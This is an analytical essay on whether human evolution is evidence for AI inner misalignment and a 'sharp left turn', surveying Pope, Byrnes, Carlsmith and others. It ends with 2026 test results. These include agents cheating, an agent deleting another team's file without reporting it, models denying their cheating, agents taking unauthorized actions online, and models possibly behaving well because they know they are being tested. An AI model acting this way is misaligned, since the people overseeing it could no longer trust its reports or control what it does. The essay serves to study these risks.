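In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Cannell thinks evolution should be scored by how many copies of human genes exist, not by what people want. He puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical species of great ape on this measure. If intelligence usually produced minds that failed by this measure, he argues, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and we don't. He expects many individuals in any species to fail to reproduce, since selection works by trying many variants and keeping some.

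TekhneMakre replies that selection favors genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not their total number. Like defection in the cooperation game, a gene that helps its carriers outdo the rest can spread until everyone has it, even if it lowers the species' total reproduction until the species goes extinct. Another commenter objects that, by this measure, a gene could score perfectly by shrinking a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it, which most people would call a failure. But selection can produce such failures. Cannell points to selection between groups and species, which may remove such genes. TekhneMakre thinks this is far weaker than selection within a species, which he believes produced nearly all of human design.

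Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where TekhneMakre said he no longer thinks it makes sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no preferences about the long-run future. He proposes the term "selection-misalignment" for cases in which a process, even one without goals, selects hard for X and produces an agent that plans and acts in pursuit of something else. He counts humans as a case, since few men are eager to donate sperm and many couples who could raise children avoid having them.

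Cannell answers that some people do go to great lengths to have as many children as possible, including men who have committed crimes to father more through sperm donation. He also says that predictions of future failure can't count as evidence, because they assume what the pessimist is trying to prove. TekhneMakre replies that what people say they want today is already evidence about their goals.

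Katja Grace, an AI researcher, judged humans even more generously in 2024. She suggests that natural selection in its broadest sense favors whatever tends to exist, whether genes, ideas, tools or rocks. She thinks humans are doing astonishingly well by that standard, because they have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. She doesn't claim that they try as hard as they could, and she sees a large chance that they destroy themselves first.

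Critics of Grace's argument reply that selection favors gaining a larger share than rivals and doesn't reward a group for existing. Their second reply, which also applies to Cannell, is that survival and power are useful for almost any goal, so a species that gains technology will probably become numerous whether or not it cares about its genes. An AI with the wrong goals would also be good at surviving, so human success on this measure gives developers little reassurance that an AI will do what they trained it to do.

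The past doesn't settle which measure is right either, because copying genes has so far meant copying DNA molecules, so everything that has happened fits both measures equally well. If people one day replace their DNA with some other technology, or move their minds into computers, they will score zero if only DNA counts but may score very well if any functional equivalent counts.

The inner-misalignment argument depends on what individual people pursue, and Soares and TekhneMakre are right that almost nobody pursues inclusive fitness as a goal, even though people can now understand it and understand that selection produced them. This is enough for an existence proof of selection-misalignment. Cannell's figures are evidence against the strong version, because so far the difference in goals hasn't produced a disaster by evolution's measure. But they are less reassuring if one AI might take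 over the world. Cannell himself says that the species-level comparison fails in that case, since it relies on the differing goals of many individuals averaging out.

### From people to AI

Pope disputes the third premise, that AI training resembles selection in the respects that matter. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that modern humans are more like a new training run on different data, because nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment and each brain starts learning from scratch in the modern world. The usual comparison instead treats modern humans as a trained system moved to a new environment. An ancient hunter who grew up on the savanna and then woke up in a modern city would be a closer match for an AI that behaves well in training and badly after release.

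The best reply is that the genes have moved to a new environment. Selection shaped the drives they build, such as the taste for sugar, in a past environment, and those drives now guide learning in the modern one. People today don't behave as if they had evolved in the modern world, which is a failure to generalize even though each brain is new.

This preserves a point about generalization but weakens the comparison with a trained network. Cannell compares the genome to the short program that specifies an AI's architecture and learning algorithm. If that is right, the human case mostly gives developers reason to worry that a reward that works in one setting may teach the wrong things in another. They can learn less from it about what happens when a network that has already learned its goals is put in a new situation.

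Yudkowsky and Soares restated the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their examples include birth control and sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sugar without supplying its energy. They conclude that the link between what a process trains for and what the resulting mind cares about is complicated and hard to predict. They add that some complications will stay hidden until an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs, and that developers can't reliably find and fix them all. The book's conclusion depends on these claims as well as the analogy. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends would tend to kill people as a side effect.

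The philosopher Will MacAskill objects that developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can test an AI in many carefully chosen environments, shape its behavior in detail, partly inspect its internal workings, and train against a desire for power. Some critics of the book therefore think selective breeding is a better analogy, as in Sotala's example of the moth breeder. One defender of the evolution analogy replies that breeding leaves out the most important change, from a setting in which an AI has few options to one in which it could take over. Developers can't safely give an AI that power as a test, and a capable AI may not believe that a simulated opportunity is real.

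Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written in late 2025 shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, reconstructs the book's main argument as follows:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such AIs want most will be a world that is nearly worthless by human standards.
3. Superintelligent AIs will be able to take over and get what they want.
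4. Therefore, building superintelligence with current methods leads to a nearly worthless world.

Carlsmith isn't sure of the first premise, partly because AI training differs from natural selection. Selection couldn't make humans want inclusive fitness, since nobody had the concept until recently, but AIs learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in training. He grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks learning it early makes the concept more likely to shape what the AI wants.

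Carlsmith argues that even if AIs do have strange drives, these would not necessarily lead to disaster. Strange drives imply that an AI will behave strangely in some situations, but disaster requires it to seek power in a harmful way in a situation it actually meets. He compares image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make on specially designed pictures but can still be reliable enough to use on new ones. Likewise, an AI might be motivated by "schmonesty", his term for a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases, and whether that is dangerous depends on which cases those are.

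Carlsmith thinks the book mostly assumes that an AI's values must be exactly right, which might be true if the AI were going to run the world without correction. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. The comparison with image classifiers leaves out AIs that behave well during testing to mislead their developers, and strange drives would make that problem harder too. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such drives.

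## Does human evolution predict a sharp left turn in AI?

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Soares treats the sudden growth of human abilities as a sign of what AI training will produce. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that this growth had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only genes reach the next generation, and selection changes them slowly. Through culture, humans also pass on part of what they learn, which Pope compares to giving each generation better training data.

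This matters because brains learn so much faster than selection changes genes. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, then for each generation of selection it preserves

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^9}{10^4} = 120{,}000$$

updates' worth of learning. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

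The calculation treats one brain update and one generation of selection as comparable steps. Pope thinks this favors selection, but that is hard to check, because an update changes one brain while a generation of selection changes what a whole species is born with. Culture would lose its advantage if a generation of selection equaled 120,000 updates, or about 17 hours of one person's learning. That seems unlikely, since gene frequencies usually change very little in one generation, but the exact figure of 100,000 means little.

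Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. To copy evolution, they would instead have to start a learner from scratch, let it take billions of steps, delete it, and then slightly adjust the design of the next one. Pope mentions model-agnostic meta-learning, which used 10 to 40 times as much computation on an inner learning process as on the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

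When developers train a new model from scratch, they lose the training of earlier models, a little as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. The loss is small because each leading model uses much more computing power than the one before. If each used five times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only a quarter as much as the newest (1/5 + 1/25 + …).

For an AI to repeat the human jump for the same reasons, Pope says, a developer would have to:

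1. deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer (he means the counterpart of the brain's learning process) whose training objective doesn't mention human values;
2. give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process;
3. let it run with no supervision or intervention from the outer process.

He compares this to a car company, run by insane space clowns, that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from that.

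Pope still thinks AI could take off quickly through either of two feedback loops. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could gather their own training data, for example by running fast cycles of biology experiments to get better at bioengineering. He expects either loop to produce a smaller jump than the one humans made, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it. He also thinks developers can study both loops in advance on current systems.

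### Is the human case evidence at all?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Pope's standard would rule out most reasoning from precedent, since the mechanism behind a past event rarely applies unchanged to a new one. He also argued that if humans had gained their abilities gradually over millions of years and consciously pursued genetic fitness, a sharp left turn in AI would surely seem less likely, so the actual history should make it seem more likely.

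Pope answered that Mowshowitz had misread him. He was rejecting a specific inference, from the human jump to general features of optimization that will cause a similar jump in AI. If $G$ is the claim that such features exist, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(G \mid \text{jump}) = \frac{P(\text{jump} \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{jump} \mid G)\,P(G) + P(\text{jump} \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose we give $G$ a 20% chance before looking at human history, and think that $G$ would make the jump certain. If the jump was impossible without $G$, the human case raises our estimate to 100%. If the jump had a 50% chance without $G$, our estimate rises to 33%. If culture would have caused the jump anyway, our estimate stays at 20%. Pope thinks we are very close to the last case. He considers Mowshowitz's imagined history almost impossible, and says it would contradict nearly all his models of how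 optimization works.

Pope's logic is right, and most events are not useful evidence about most others. But his conclusion that human evolution provides no evidence requires near certainty that culture explains the jump. Anyone less sure should consider $G$ at least slightly more likely.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks nobody understands the jump well enough to be that certain. Many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another monkey do it, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. If this kind of inheritance is so useful and evolved so often, it is surprising that humans could still gain so much from it.

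He suggests that the important change could have been fire, symbolic language, better cooperation, or the start of cultural evolution as a second search process running across many brains. To show why the cause matters, he imagines a world in which repeating a certain 128-bit string lets our ancestors cast a spell. They might have been able to pass on the string long before anyone found it, and the change would have been sudden when someone did. If the cause was more like this, the human case could be evidence for sudden jumps in AI.

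Pope replied that the other channels were saturated. An animal that imitates its parents gets roughly the same head start they did, so nothing builds up, whereas human culture keeps growing and each generation starts further ahead. This is a good answer to the beaver example, since beaver dams don't improve from century to century, but it doesn't explain why only humans developed culture that accumulates. Kulveit thinks imitation could already carry more than an animal's brain can learn, so the channel's capacity wasn't the limit.

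Pope says his argument doesn't depend on why humans were the species that made the jump. It assumes only that a huge reserve of wasted learning was one necessary cause, and he sees no comparable reserve in AI training. Kulveit objects that this version is harder to refute and less informative about AI. A commenter on Pope's essay notes that farming societies later pulled far ahead of people who already had culture, so at least one more jump needs explaining.

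### Byrnes and the story of Ev

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on AI safety and neuroscience, suggests what other animals may have lacked. He argues that scientific progress has three ingredients: people generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that seem true or useful, and keep building on those. Pope describes the transmission of ideas at length but omits selection and open-ended accumulation.

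Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. Pope accepts that something like this could work for AI. A system that is better at recognizing good outputs than at producing them can produce many, keep the best and train on those. Byrnes thinks this still understates human judgment, which also improves with practice, even without outside confirmation. He rejects Pope's suggestion that new data would be the bottleneck. Some scientists make much more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they have a better idea of what to measure and what the results mean.

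An AI with all three ingredients would keep discovering new options and so cause its own distribution shift. Byrnes considers this the core of Soares's argument, because evidence would keep correcting the AI's beliefs but not its goals.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. He replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who wants humans to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She starts 100,000 years ago by giving them brains that learn during life and drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests groups of them in Africa and adjusts the design until they behave in ways that serve their fitness, though she can't make them want fitness itself. She then leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns to find people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video games instead of the landscape, and taking Ozempic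 to suppress the hunger she gave them.

In this version, Ev stands for AI developers, learning within a lifetime for AI training, and her long absence for a period when AIs work things out without close human oversight. The story leaves out natural selection, so the dispute over whether selection has an objective doesn't arise, since Ev has one by stipulation. It also leaves out the race between genes and culture on which Pope's arithmetic depends. It keeps drives that only roughly track the designer's goal. It also keeps the historical fact that people, with much the same brains and no outside help, went from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and that their behavior moved further from fitness as their options grew.

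Ev's surprise is fictional, however, and a more careful designer might have foreseen some of it. Besides the advantages MacAskill lists, developers can watch AIs while they work, which Byrnes considers the most important difference. But he doubts that people will stay involved at every step once AIs can develop new ideas alone, and he doesn't think testing beforehand can predict what an AI will want after years of developing them. One commenter adds that developers give AIs a far more detailed picture of what people want, through millions of texts, than Ev gave humans of what she wanted, through a few crude drives.

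*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) restates the dispute in terms of "slack", meaning how far an inner learning process can go before the outer process corrects it. Evolution and Ev both allowed an enormous amount of slack. People can directly investigate how much current AI training allows.

### Do current AIs have an inner learning loop?

Pope wrote before reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The model writes out its reasoning, often at length, and training rewards it if the final answer passes a check. Within one chain it can try an approach, find a mistake and try another, which is a kind of learning.

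This only partly meets Pope's conditions. A reward for correct answers in mathematics doesn't depend on human values, but the model has already learned a lot about them from human writing. The difference in scale is also smaller. Even if we count every token (a word or piece of a word) as a learning step, a chain of 100,000 tokens has 12,000 times fewer steps than the 1.2 billion updates in Pope's human generation. Training also makes successful reasoning more likely next time, whereas selection can't copy a good hunter's memories into the genes. Developers can score the reasoning as well as the answer, although a model that loses reward for bad reasoning may learn to hide it.

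Agents that keep memories are a closer match for culture. In 2023 Kulveit complained that anything new you explained to GPT-4 was lost when you opened a new chat. In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that public models could accumulate knowledge only within a single context (the text a model has in front of it) or through further training. An agent that saves notes for later sessions gets around this limit without changing its parameters. If developers trained agents in isolation and then let them share notes, some learning that used to disappear would start to build up outside training, much as in Pope's account of humans.

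How much this adds depends on whether the agents can recognize which notes are worth keeping, because accumulating mistakes isn't progress. Byrnes says Pope left out this selection step.

### The pace of progress in 2025 and 2026

AI doing AI research, one of Pope's two loops, is clearly under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

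Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A factor of 1.7 is far smaller than Pope's 100,000, which fits his prediction of a less abrupt takeoff, but the loop of AI speeding up AI progress may still be at an early stage.

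Whether it will keep accelerating is a separate question. According to Davidson (2026) in *Updates from METR report*, for that to happen, more capable AIs have to add usefully to research labor, the extra labor has to produce more research even when computing power for experiments is scarce, and the extra research has to produce more capable AIs. Davidson now thinks that gains in capability add much more to research labor than he had believed. He has changed his mind only slightly about computing power, which could still become a bottleneck, and he considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

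Byrnes would not call any of this a sharp left turn. He compares AIs building better AIs to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants, which isn't how humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons. He has in mind a system that keeps learning by itself, without anyone giving it a better design or new data.

METR also tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best models at about 50 minutes in March 2025, with a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before its November 2026 update. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving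 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This growth is fast, but it does not look like a single sudden jump.

Some of the speed-up may come from chain-of-thought training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that the same may not be true for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Results on real work also differ from those on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

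AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself, but that is no longer true. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. The proof has a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every step.

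Byrnes's point about judgment is still open, because Lean can check finished proofs as often as training requires, but no program does the same for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business. Finding a hard proof must also take some sense of which unfinished ideas are worth pursuing, so the new proofs are evidence that AIs have good judgment in mathematics. They don't show whether AIs can acquire it in fields where they never had a checker.

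METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still seem to lag well behind when they must use judgment without a checker, as Byrnes would expect of systems that haven't yet made the transition he describes.

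### Have alignment methods carried over?

Pope also predicted that alignment methods would mostly keep working through sudden gains in capability. He listed eight methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better use of training data. He didn't expect any of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. His main exception was methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new architecture might break. He considered it riskier for AIs to refine their own training data, since models get their values largely from data. Mowshowitz objected that the methods' success on systems of similar ability is weak evidence about how they will work on the much more capable systems that Soares worries about. Pope replied that he was arguing only that AI-driven research would not itself cause misalignment.

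Models have since become far more capable, and some of their misbehavior can now be measured. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

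Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra is among the most capable models available, so more capable models evidently don't have to cheat more. This supports Pope, at least for a failure that developers know about and can train against. The wide range also suggests good behavior depends heavily on how developers train their models.

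Other tests are less encouraging. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes another UK evaluation, in which agents took unauthorized actions online.

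Pope argued that training a model to do something mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. This wider effect is closer to what pessimists expect, although it also gives developers a reason to fix cheating early.

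None of these tests recreates the situation Soares describes. An agent that cheats on a file-storage task isn't choosing between obedience and taking over, and a capable model might behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Byrnes argues that since the sharp left turn hasn't happened, the behavior of today's models can't show what will happen after it. Pope's narrower prediction is easier to test. In 2023 he proposed measuring whether a single advance in capability makes a particular alignment method less effective. Gray Swan compares finished models, whose developers may have changed both the capabilities and the alignment methods at once.
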